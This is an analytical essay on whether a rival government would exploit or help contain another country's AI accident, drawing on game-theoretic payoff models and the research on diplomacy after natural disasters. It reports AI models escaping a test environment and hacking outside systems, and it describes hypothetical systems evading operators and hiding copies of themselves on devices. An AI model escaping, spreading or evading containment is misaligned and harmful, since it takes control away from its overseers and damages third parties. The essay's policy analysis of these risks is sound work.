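# Whether a State Would Treat a Rival's AI Accident as an Opportunity or a Shared Emergency

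## What counts as a rival's AI accident, and what can other governments do about it?

An AI accident is serious harm or danger from an AI system that its developer and home government did not intend. A system that runs a port might disrupt cargo schedules across half a continent, or an experimental model might escape a test and break into somebody else's computers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had done the latter. The state of origin is the country whose company or government was running the system when the trouble began. Its allies face a fairly easy decision, which is to protect themselves and help if they can. The onlooker, a rival government deciding how to respond, faces a harder one, because the accident may threaten it too but also leaves a competitor embarrassed and distracted.

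The most important rivalry is between the United States and China. Their companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems, so each country is a likely state of origin, and each has the most to gain from the other's trouble. Their leaders have started to treat AI risk as a shared concern. Worry about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

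### Accidents, attacks, crimes and bugs

What separates an accident from an attack is intent. If a government points an AI system at another country's power grid, the harm is the purpose. Criminal misuse has a human author too: the developer never wanted the theft or the sabotage, but the person typing the instructions did. In an accident no person chose the harm. (Officials abroad may be unable to tell which of these they are looking at, which is a serious problem of its own.)

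Some cases are hard to classify as accidents. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control ranges from accidental to intentional, and can result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. If an angry engineer publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that is not an accident. But someone still has to contain the system by stopping it and preventing further harm, including by finding and shutting down any copies. Intent matters more for blame than for containment, which is much the same whoever released the model.

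AI accidents are hardest to distinguish from ordinary software failures, because AI systems are software and fail in ordinary ways. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as reliability failures, and treats loss of control separately. Most reliability failures never concern a foreign ministry, and they count as AI accidents only when the harm or danger is serious. Suppose an AI system that balances a regional power grid misreads a sensor and blacks out a city, and engineers switch it off within ten minutes. That is an AI accident, even though nobody lost control of the system for long.

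Loss of control is an AI accident in which the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Definitions vary widely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), applies it to any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Gruetzemacher's definition would probably exclude OpenAI's July escape, while the bill's could include a badly behaved chatbot. A definition based on whether operators can promptly stop the system falls somewhere between the two.

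Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also offer a scale based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some damage but is relatively easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. Rivalry matters most for bounded loss of control. Foreign governments can do little to help with a deviation, though they may take satisfaction in it, and no government would survive human extinction to benefit from it.

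Gruetzemacher uses "accidental" only for failures that arise from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them, such as automated agents that drain a market faster than humans can intervene. He calls a system that works to undermine human control "adversarial." Between governments, both are accidents because no state intended either, but they require different responses. An automatic circuit breaker can halt a runaway feedback loop, and engineers can reset it quickly. If a system evades its operators, officials would have to escalate step by step and hold each step until they had verified that the threat was gone.

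Governments have no common scale for classifying AI accidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A Chinese standards committee has since sorted incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the think tank RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no shared framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which it should trigger an emergency response. Two governments could therefore look at the same event in good faith and disagree about whether it was an emergency.

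### What the onlooker sees, and when

How much a rival government knows depends mostly on how far the accident travels.

In an internal accident, the developer stops the system inside its own network. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) calls potential harm a hazard and actual harm an incident, so this kind of accident is a hazard. Other governments would usually see nothing. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. If the developer keeps quiet, other governments have to rely on spies and leaks. Weeks before its models breached an outside company, OpenAI missed signs that they were breaking out of their test environments. The public learned of those signs only in late August, from a technical report described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin,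 2026).

Even the home government may not know about an accident. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Legislators had earlier narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. State officials said the July hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When a developer does file a report, foreign readers learn little from it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's annual summary gives only anonymised, aggregated information (Plural Policy bill digest).

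A domestic accident harms third parties in the state of origin, such as a hospital or another company. These victims have their own reasons to speak publicly, so other governments find out at roughly the same time as the newspapers, and they tend to learn the effects before the cause. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a security incident the week before OpenAI said on 21 July that its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Between the two announcements, the break-in was public but nobody had publicly admitted causing it. American officials did not immediately provide more information, and the FBI was still declining to comment on 23 July, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

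More information came out slowly, through investigators and the courts. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-November the attorney general sued, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Foreign diplomats can read court filings, but one that arrives nearly four months after the hack is too late to help with containment, although it can still be used for propaganda.

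Reporting deadlines help regulators learn of accidents sooner. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California when death or serious injury is imminent, 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's law, and two days under the European Union's voluntary code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. European regulators could therefore hear of an American accident within days, but the Chinese government would have to wait for someone to tell it.

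In a cross-border accident, the AI system spreads copies of itself to other countries or does damage there. One of those countries may be the first to notice, in its own banks or on its own servers, perhaps before anyone in the state of origin realises that something is wrong. But it would see only symptoms, such as hostile traffic from an American data centre, which would look the same whoever or whatever sent it.

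Mild versions of this have already happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, further hacks by OpenAI's models came to light, including, Duball reports, unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. By the end of September the company had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. What looked like a domestic problem in July had become an international one by the autumn, so an accident's category can change while a foreign government is still deciding what to do.

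How much a rival government can help also depends on how far the accident spreads. Gruetzemacher's lowest class of response covers events that a developer can halt without outside help, by disrupting a single data centre at most. More severe classes involve shutting down whole cloud regions and cutting national networks, and the most severe accidental cases call for simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions. Once a system has entrenched itself in several countries, Gruetzemacher sees only two options, coordination or breaching other nations' sovereignty. If a copy of an American system were running on a server in Shenzhen, American engineers would have no authority to shut it down, but Chinese officials could do so within an afternoon if they knew about it and wanted to.

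### Exploiting, standing aside and helping

Standing aside means protecting one's own country without helping the rival or taking advantage of the accident. Officials warn banks and hospitals, block traffic from the affected addresses, tell domestic developers to check their own systems, and otherwise say little. This is probably the easiest response to overlook because it leaves so little trace. It can also resemble exploitation. Banning the foreign company's products while the danger lasts is self-protection, but the ban no longer counts as that if it stays in place afterwards and domestic firms pick up the customers.

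A government treats the accident as a shared emergency when it sees the accident as a danger to itself and works with the state of origin to contain it. It might pass on logs from its own networks, order cloud companies on its territory to find and shut down copies of the system, or lend specialists. The two governments might time their network cuts so that the system cannot move from one country to the other. A government can also help by holding off on something, such as a naval exercise, so that the other side's commanders have less to worry about. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat would put everyone back where they started, and imagines a system hiding pieces of itself on consumer devices until the emergency measures end. One country that fails to search thoroughly could therefore undo the work of the rest.

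Exploiting an accident means using it to gain an advantage over the state of origin. There are four kinds of advantage, and some interfere with containment much more than others.

Propaganda takes the least effort. Diplomats and state newspapers present the accident as proof that the rival's companies are reckless or its government incompetent. This doesn't stop engineers from shutting down a server, but the mockery makes it harder for the state of origin to admit more bad news and more humiliating for it to accept help.

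A country can gain commercially from a rival's accident by winning over the rival's customers. Its companies market their own models as safer, its trade officials make the same pitch to third countries, and its regulators may bar the foreign firm from the home market. These moves mostly don't interfere with containing the accident, and moving customers off a compromised service could even help. They do interfere when a company withholds technical information because sharing it would help a competitor recover.

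Gathering intelligence from the accident conflicts directly with containing it. Spies might copy the escaped model's weights, study how it got through the defences, or enter the developer's network while its security staff are busy. An agency that has captured a copy has strong reasons to keep it, but containment requires that no copies remain. Intruders also leave traces, so the defenders have to work out which came from the runaway system and which from a foreign service.

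Exploiting the accident for military gain does the most harm. A government could move forces, press a territorial claim or launch cyberattacks while the accident occupies the other side's leaders and networks. That takes people away from containment and gives the state of origin a strong reason to hide how bad the accident is. It may also persuade that state that the accident was an attack all along.

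A government's public tone is therefore a poor guide to how its response affects safety. It may mock its rival on television without making anyone less safe, or offer sympathy while its spies keep a copy of the AI, which leaves the danger in place.

### Several responses at once

The parts of a government also rarely act together. After an American accident, China's computer emergency team could send technical warnings to its American counterparts while a party newspaper ran a gleeful editorial and an intelligence service pursued its own plans without telling either. After a Chinese accident, one US department might offer help while members of Congress demanded sanctions and American firms advertised to Chinese companies' customers. Containment depends on the actions of whoever controls the servers and the spies. Those are also the actions outsiders see least. Officials tend to help quietly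 and gloat in public, so anyone judging from speeches will probably overestimate the hostility.

A government's mix of opportunism and cooperation can change within weeks. It depends largely on exposure, meaning how much that government would lose if containment failed, and exposure can rise overnight. A government might spend the first few days enjoying what looks like a rival's domestic embarrassment, then find copies of the system on its own universities' machines and ask the rival for technical details. Cooperation can also give way to opportunism, as when officials who shared data during the emergency come back a month later with a demand for compensation and a ban on the company's products.

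## When does it pay to exploit the accident, stand aside or help?

Exposure matters so much because the onlooker's other stakes are usually limited. An AI system loose in the onlooking government's own banks and power stations could do damage many times larger than what it would gain from a rival's embarrassment or lose by lending the rival some engineers. The small model below illustrates how these stakes trade off. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, so the numbers only show how the best choice changes when one of them changes.

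### The model

Suppose an American company loses control of a system and the Chinese government is the onlooker. (The reasoning is the same with the countries swapped.) Let q be the probability that the Americans contain the system without Chinese help. Help raises that probability by h, and exploitation lowers it by x. If containment fails, China loses L, its exposure. China gains G by exploiting the accident. If it helps, it gives up c, which covers staff, equipment and any advantage lost by sharing information or speeding its rival's recovery. G, L and c are in the same arbitrary units.

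The average payoff from each choice is then:

- Standing aside: −(1 − q)L
- Helping: −(1 − q − h)L − c
- Exploiting: G − (1 − q + x)L

Helping beats standing aside if hL > c, meaning the extra safety is worth more than what the government gives up to help. Exploiting beats standing aside if G > xL. Helping beats exploiting if (h + x)L > G + c. The last condition adds h and x because a government that switches from exploiting to helping makes containment more likely both by ending its interference (x) and by contributing (h).

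None of the three conditions contains q, so an official in Beijing who argues that the Americans will probably cope by themselves hasn't yet given a reason to exploit the accident. The choice depends on how much China's behaviour changes the odds. But q limits how useful help can be. If the Americans already have a 98% chance of success, help can add at most two percentage points.

### A worked example

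Suppose q is 0.7, h is 0.15 and x is 0.10. The Americans then have a 70% chance of containing the system alone, 85% with Chinese help and 60% if China exploits the accident. China gives up 4 by helping and gains 10 by exploiting.

| China's loss if containment fails (L) | Exploit | Stand aside | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2 | −6 | −7 |
| 40 | −6 | −12 | −10 |
| 56 | −12.4 | −16.8 | −12.4 |
| 100 | −30 | −30 | −19 |

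When L is 20, China makes a net gain by exploiting the accident, even though doing so raises its own risk of disaster. Once L reaches 56, helping is better than exploiting. By 100, exploiting is no better than doing nothing, because the added risk cancels out the gain.

The row for 40 is probably the most troubling. Helping would serve China better than standing aside, as it does whenever L is above about 27, but exploiting the accident would serve it better still. So a government can face a real danger, have useful help to offer, and still do best by exploiting the accident. An American diplomat who convinces Beijing that the accident threatens China may not have given it enough reason to help.

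Standing aside is never the best choice with these numbers. It can be best only if c/h is larger than G/x, which happens when helping takes a large sacrifice for little benefit and exploiting adds a lot of risk for little gain. Suppose Chinese engineers could add only two percentage points to the chance of containment (h = 0.02) and L is 150. Standing aside then gives −45, compared with −46 for helping and −50 for exploiting. With this value of h, standing aside is best when L is between 100 and 200, and helping is best above 200. This case could describe a runaway system inside a single company's data centre, where foreigners can do little good but a foreign intruder could still do harm.

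### Gloating and helping at once

So far the model has represented exploitation as an all-or-nothing choice, but a government can take some kinds of gain and leave others. The next table splits the same totals (a gain of 10 and a reduction of 0.10) among propaganda, commercial, intelligence and military gains, using shares that are also invented.

| Kind of gain | Worth | Cut in the chance of containment | Stops paying when L is above |
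|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 1 | 0 | never |
| Commercial | 4 | 0.01 | 400 |
| Intelligence | 3 | 0.04 | 75 |
| Military | 2 | 0.05 | 40 |

The model's most useful result is that a gain that doesn't hinder containment at all is worth taking however dangerous the accident is, and is compatible with helping. As exposure rises, a calculating government would give up military pressure first and spying next, while its newspapers would keep mocking and its companies would keep selling. At L = 100, it would get −15 by helping while keeping the propaganda and the customers, compared with −19 by helping and giving up every gain.

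Letting the rival keep those gains also makes it more willing to cooperate, since helping then beats full exploitation once L passes 37.5, compared with 56 for pure help. A state of origin that wants assistance therefore has a reason to tolerate some gloating, because a rival that must first give up its propaganda and sales pitch will help only if the accident is more frightening.

Propaganda is harmless, though, only if it doesn't discourage the state of origin from cooperating. At L = 100, each percentage point drop in the chance of containment raises the onlooker's expected loss by 1, which is as much as the propaganda is worth in this example. A sneering editorial probably wouldn't lower the chance that much, but a foreign minister who accused the Americans of hiding something just before their engineers were due to share their logs probably would.

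### How much is a rival's accident worth?

Military gains are the easiest to overestimate. Political scientists use "window" to mean a period when a shift in relative power tempts a state to act before the chance passes. In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera argues that such shifts encourage attacks by states that expect to weaken. He argues that they also rush diplomacy and make agreements less valuable, since a state that is about to grow stronger may not keep its word. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably came from windows or false beliefs about them.

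An AI accident would distract the state of origin for days or weeks, and the onlooker's relative position would worsen as that state recovered. The onlooker would therefore be in the position of the declining power in Levy's *Preventive War*, which reasons that war is "better now than later" because waiting means facing a stronger adversary on worse terms. An onlooker could apply the same reasoning to steps well short of war, such as pressing a territorial claim while the other side's cyber command is busy.

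But Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, describe windows as "common in perception, rare in reality", and cite Bismarck's view that preventive war is usually suicide from fear of death. His examples include Germany's fear of a growing Russia in 1914 and Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Both countries lost. He concludes in the book that aggressors are more often punished than rewarded, and that states habitually exaggerate the size of their windows.

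Nuclear weapons further limit the opportunity for military action. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even enormous economic and military advantages from artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people) would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If a lasting advantage of that size isn't enough, a brief disruption from an accident at a rival's AI company wouldn't be either, because the rival would still have its missiles.

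However, leaders act on what they believe G to be. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that decisionmakers' expectations about AI affect stability regardless of what the technology can do, and that fear of a rival's breakthrough could be enough to provoke an attack. A general who believes an accident has blinded the other side may recommend a move that a better-informed general would dismiss.

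Van Evera's reassuring evidence also comes from wars, and a rival could take much of what an AI accident offers by means far short of war. Copying an escaped model's weights requires no invasion and might save a developer months of work. Opportunities for theft could therefore be fairly common and quite real even if opportunities for conquest are not. A government would probably be harder to talk out of pursuing an intelligence gain than a military one.

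### What does it cost to help a rival?

The engineers' time needed to help matters little compared with the harm a failed containment could do. If a state has a strong reason not to help, it is mostly that helping benefits a competitor, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much governments mind that. Liberal theorists of the 1980s, such as Robert Keohane, held that states care mainly about their own benefit and can cooperate when both sides gain. Grieco (1988) replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that they had misunderstood how much the lack of a world government inhibits cooperation. In his realist view, states also care about relative gains, meaning how their position changes compared with a rival's, and may reject a deal that benefits them because it would benefit the other side more.

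Suppose China would lose L and the United States M if containment failed, and Chinese leaders give some weight k to the gap between the two. The loss then feels to them like L − k(M − L). If L is 100, M is 200 and k is 0.5, a loss of 100 feels like a loss of 50. That is below the threshold of 56, so a government that would otherwise have helped would exploit the accident instead. If both countries would lose the same amount, the gap is zero and k makes no difference, however bitter the rivalry. If China would lose more than the United States, caring about relative position gives it a further reason to help.

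Rivalry most affects a state's response when the accident harms one country much more than the other. This will usually be the case early on, because the accident starts in one country. Rivalry matters less once copies of the system are running in both.

The size of k depends on circumstances. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, where earlier writers had assumed that states simply have different preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, summarises Powell's 1994 review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, as arguing that how much states worry about relative gains depends on their security environment, including how easily one state could use an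 advantage to attack another. In the essay, Powell also objects to Grieco's assertion that any description of a state's interests must include a separate term for relative gains. On Powell's account, k is something to explain, and it could differ between accidents or between kinds of help.

If Chinese officials give the Americans a list of infected servers in Shenzhen, they reveal little that could later be used against China, but explaining how they detected the infection may reveal how China watches its networks. The first kind of help carries little risk between almost any two rivals, while the second is risky even when relations are good. A government will also consider what it gets in return. A state of origin in serious trouble might promise to share its safety research or relax its trade restrictions, but Van Evera's point about agreements applies here, because the state will have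 less reason to keep its promises once it has recovered. A sensible onlooker would give them little weight.

### Does rivalry swamp shared danger?

Exploiting the accident can still be the better choice when the escaped system is more dangerous, because a more capable system can do more harm but is also worth more to whoever captures a copy. Suppose that in the worked example a far more capable system raises L from 20 to 200 and G from 10 to 100. Exploiting then gives +20 and helping gives −34. The onlooker still does best by exploiting, even though exposure is well above the old threshold of 56.

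Reaching AGI first could well bring large rewards. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage among the possibilities. A government that believes this will be reluctant to help the front-runner recover from an accident. The contest is also largely between two countries, and Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern over who gains more impedes cooperation between two actors but matters less when there are more. However, Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the analysis of larger numbers depends on two inaccurate assumptions, so the presence of Europe or India may not soften the rivalry much.

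The best reply is that G doesn't grow as fast as L in the accidents that matter most. An onlooker can gain from a stolen model only if it can control the model, and a system is most dangerous when nobody can. If a Chinese laboratory captured an American model that had just defeated its developer's safeguards, the laboratory would have the same trouble controlling it. The theft could still be attractive, because the laboratory might learn from the weights without running the model freely, or might believe that its own engineers are better. But the tenfold increase in G seems too large for a serious loss of control. It is more plausible when a valuable and fairly manageable system has leaked.

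Shared danger can also change the game the two governments are playing. Realists often describe rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. In the blog post's version, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, but a side that defects while the other cooperates loses nothing and leaves its partner to lose 10. Each side therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up losing 5. Dividing up a disgraced company's customers is at least as competitive, since every customer one side gains is one the other loses. Containment is different because neither country gains by letting a copy of the AI survive if it would badly damage both. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

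A serious accident may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other won't. The onlooker would like to help if the state of origin is honest about what happened, and the state of origin would like to be honest if the onlooker doesn't steal what it learns. Mistrust on either side can prevent this cooperation. In the essay's discussion, its author adds that when leaders see very little risk of catastrophe, both sides may prefer racing to a mutual pause, provided the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

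Two RAND studies of the race to AGI reach compatible results. In the model from Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both are more likely to speed up. When the risks outweigh the advantage, they may still speed up, but cooperation is easier to sustain once it starts.

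Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose to sabotage each other's AI efforts. Root then added "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition made the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because people usually hope that players who expect to meet again will behave better. Root found conditions that could support cooperation, specifically on preventing proliferation, only after he added risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

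That is encouraging for containment, because hunting down copies of an escaped system is a way of stopping proliferation. But Root's players are deciding how to behave in a race, while the catastrophe is still hypothetical. In an accident, the danger has already arrived, which should make it harder to ignore, but the rival is also weakened, which makes exploiting the rival more tempting. Root's result supports the idea that shared catastrophic risk can overcome rivalry, but it can't show which of these two pressures would be stronger in an accident.

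A state would probably treat a rival's AI accident as an opportunity if the accident looks manageable, mostly hurts the rival and involves something worth stealing. It is much more likely to treat the accident as a shared emergency once nobody can control the system and it could do comparable damage in both countries.

### Leaders who misjudge, discount or disagree

All of this assumes that the onlooker knows its own exposure, but in the first days it will be guessing. It can lose far more by wrongly exploiting the accident than by wrongly helping. In the worked example, a government that helps when it should have exploited loses at most 14, which is the gain it gave up plus the cost of the help. A government that exploits when it should have helped loses 11 if L turns out to be 100, and 136 if L is 600.

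An accident can therefore justify help even when it is probably minor. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that L is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 600. The average is 78, which is above the threshold of 56. A cabinet that averages over the possibilities would help, while one that plans for the most likely case would exploit the accident. Leaders under pressure may well plan for the most likely case, particularly if the unlikely one has never happened before.

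They may also care less about losses that come later. Exploiting the accident brings headlines and stolen files this week, whereas a hidden copy of the system might do its damage next year. If leaders count later losses at half their value, helping doesn't become the better choice until L reaches 112. Patient governments aren't always safer partners, though. A government that thinks in decades will take next year's damage seriously, but it will also put a high value on a lasting lead in AI, which raises G. Levy's preventive reasoning applies only to such governments, because leaders who don't worry about their position in ten years wouldn't fight now to protect it.

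The model's least realistic assumption may be that a government adds up its gains and losses and makes one decision. Grieco notes a large literature, much of it about crises, on how bureaucratic politics, small groups and individual psychology undermine the unity and rationality of states. In the model's terms, each agency has its own G and L. Take the intelligence theft from the second table, which is worth 3 but adds four percentage points of risk. If L is 150, the theft gives the country an expected loss of 6, twice the gain. Now suppose the spy agency gets all the credit but feels only a fifth of the damage. Its gain is 3 and its expected loss is 1.2, so the theft will probably go ahead unless someone senior is paying attention.

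The model also leaves out sympathy, reputation and the hope of getting help in return. Governments sometimes make sacrifices to help a rival after an earthquake. The calculation above implies that they never should, because an earthquake can't copy itself across borders as an AI might, so the onlooker's own exposure is close to zero.

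## What happens between rivals after natural disasters?

Governments sometimes help a rival even when its disaster doesn't threaten them. Greece and Turkey nearly went to war in 1996, but they sent rescue teams to each other after earthquakes in 1999, although the damage in one country posed no danger to the other. Sympathy, reputation or some other motive must influence governments, at least when helping requires little sacrifice. Natural disasters are common enough for researchers to compare many cases over more than a century, which nobody can yet do for AI accidents.

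### Do rivals attack a stricken country?

The political scientist Travis Nelson looked for opportunistic attacks after disasters that killed at least 10,000 people. The blog post *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010) summarises his results. He found no case since 1950 in which an opponent started a conflict with a country recovering from such a disaster. But the countries hit by these disasters sometimes started conflicts themselves, most often when the disaster had set off or worsened civil conflict and the government had managed the recovery very badly.

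Disasters on that scale are rare, though, and only some of them hit a country with a rival able to attack it. If there were 30 such cases, each with a 9% chance of an attack, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none. The count may also miss wars that start before a disaster. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a game-theoretic study, argues that states in disaster-prone areas may fight early because they expect a future disaster to shift the balance of power.

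Nelson's result also concerns only military exploitation, so his count would leave out a rival that spread propaganda, stole files or took over export markets after an earthquake. The wider literature mostly agrees with him about war. The Global Challenges Foundation's literature review *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019) covers only violence within states, on the grounds that disasters are unlikely to cause wars between them.

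Disasters may still make rivals quarrel sooner. In *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010, using duration models to estimate how long a pair goes before its next militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force). They found strong support for their prediction that this gap is shorter when the pair experiences a rapid-onset disaster such as an earthquake. They attribute this to leaders who handle a disaster badly and then act aggressively abroad to distract the public. They expected this to be most frequent in pairs with serious internal strife and several rivalries.

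Both studies can be right if the stricken country starts the disputes. But shorter gaps don't show who started a dispute, because an opportunistic neighbour would shorten them too. Internal strife doesn't show it either, because it gives a country's leaders more to distract people from but also makes the country a more tempting target. Nelson's count is better evidence that the stricken country starts the disputes, at least after the deadliest disasters.

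After an AI accident, some of the danger could come from the state where it began. A government that had handled an AI's escape badly would have a motive to accuse its rival of sabotage, and the rival might then retaliate even if it had meant to stay out.

An average effect can also hide cases that go in opposite directions. *Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) examined 21 armed conflicts that were under way when a major climate-related disaster struck. Six escalated, seven de-escalated and eight didn't change, and the changes came only in countries highly vulnerable to disasters. A disaster can reduce fighting simply by making it harder to fight. *De-escalation and diplomacy* (Ide, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes this in the civil wars in Kashmir after the 2005 earthquake and in Bangladesh after a 2007 cyclone. But people who are already fighting face a different choice from a rival at peace,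 so these results are weak evidence about whether such a rival would attack.

*Natural Disasters, Asymmetric Exposure, and War* (Sawada, 2025) offers a model to explain why the evidence is so mixed. In the model, a disaster's effect depends on how resilient each of two groups is, and opportunistic attacks occur when the two are similarly resilient. This need not contradict the idea that equal exposure makes rivals cooperate, because two groups can be equally prone to drought without suffering it at the same time, so one may be strong while the other is weak. An AI system loose in both countries would hurt both at once. Sawada tests the model on droughts and conflicts within African countries, a very different setting from rivalry between nuclear-armed states.

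### Can a disaster bring rivals together?

The most influential answer comes from Ilan Kelman, who has studied "disaster diplomacy" for more than two decades. On his website, Disaster Diplomacy, he argues that a disaster can speed up diplomacy over weeks or months if the two sides already had another basis for it, such as trade links or secret negotiations, but that it doesn't create new diplomacy. Over several years, changes of leader, distrust and old grievances matter more than the disaster, and a disaster sometimes makes relations worse.

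Kelman's clearest example in *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* (E-International Relations) compares two civil conflicts affected by the December 2004 tsunami. The Indonesian government and rebels in Aceh opened negotiations 48 hours before the wave struck and signed a peace deal the following August. The disaster gave leaders who already wanted an agreement an excuse to reach one. Nobody knows whether they would have reached one without it, although many earlier attempts had failed. The tsunami also devastated Sri Lanka, where disputes over aid made the conflict worse and the army eventually won by force.

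Kelman's theory is hard to refute unless someone identifies the "pre-existing basis" for diplomacy in advance. Almost any two countries have some trade, cultural contact or quiet diplomacy, so if they reconcile after an earthquake, a historian can nearly always find such a basis. Kelman accepts that researchers have yet to explore many historical archives, and that a case of diplomacy created by a disaster alone could still turn up.

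### Two earthquakes that helped and one that didn't

Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, 1976, 1987 and 1996, the last time over two uninhabited islets. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and three weeks later another killed 143 in Greece. Greece's largest newspaper declared, "We all are Turks." People in both countries queued to give cash, clothing and blood, and a few offered their kidneys.

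The reconciliation had started before the first earthquake. The two foreign ministers, George Papandreou and Ismail Cem, had exchanged letters in May and June and set up a working group on less contentious subjects such as tourism and organised crime. The talks gained momentum after the earthquakes. *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* records dozens of bilateral agreements and memoranda between 1999 and 2009, compared with 19 agreements in all the years before. Trade grew about sixfold between 1998 and 2008.

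Those figures don't separate the effect of the earthquakes from the effects of the ministers' talks and Greece's decision to support Turkish membership of the European Union. But they fit Kelman's account reasonably well, as does the limited progress that followed. When the two prime ministers met in 2010, their governments signed 21 agreements and memoranda on matters such as education, energy and transport, but made no significant progress on the territorial disputes.

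Cooperation on disaster response also had limits. The two governments announced a joint rescue unit soon after the earthquakes, but it did not hold its first real-time exercise until December 2010. Each country also offered to run a regional tsunami warning centre, but by 2009 neither centre had shared live data from its tide gauges, apparently because of the dispute over territorial waters. The governments let each other's rescuers into their cities but withheld sensor readings that could save lives on both coasts. Sharing network logs after an AI accident would be a similar step, and probably a harder one.

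The earthquake that killed tens of thousands of people in the Iranian city of Bam on 26 December 2003 did not bring Iran and the United States closer. The United States sent relief teams, although President George W. Bush had placed Iran in an "axis of evil" less than two years before. Secretary of State Colin Powell then said that dialogue should remain possible, which journalists took as a sign of improving relations. But Kelman, in *Disaster Diplomacy is Dead! Long live Diplomacy!*, pointed out that a deputy of Powell's had told the Senate much the same in October, before the earthquake. Bush said his policy hadn't changed, and Iran rejected his offer to send a high-level delegation. Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, wanted to keep humanitarian matters apart from "deep and chronic political problems". An article in The Korea Times (2012) concluded that earthquakes in Iran had never improved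 its relations with the United States.

The contrast supports Kelman's theory, since Greece and Turkey had a working group while the United States and Iran had little more than a hint of willingness to talk. But it isn't an independent test, because the 1999 earthquakes helped inspire the theory. And if relations had improved after Bam, people would probably now count the October testimony as the pre-existing basis.

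Bam is in one way the more encouraging case for AI, because the Americans helped and the Iranians let them in even though neither government wanted better relations. Containing an AI accident needs that kind of practical help for a few days or weeks, not a lasting reconciliation. The pessimism in the disaster diplomacy literature is mostly about whether rescue work leads to peace, so it isn't evidence that rivals won't do that work.

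### The help that the United States declined after Hurricane Katrina

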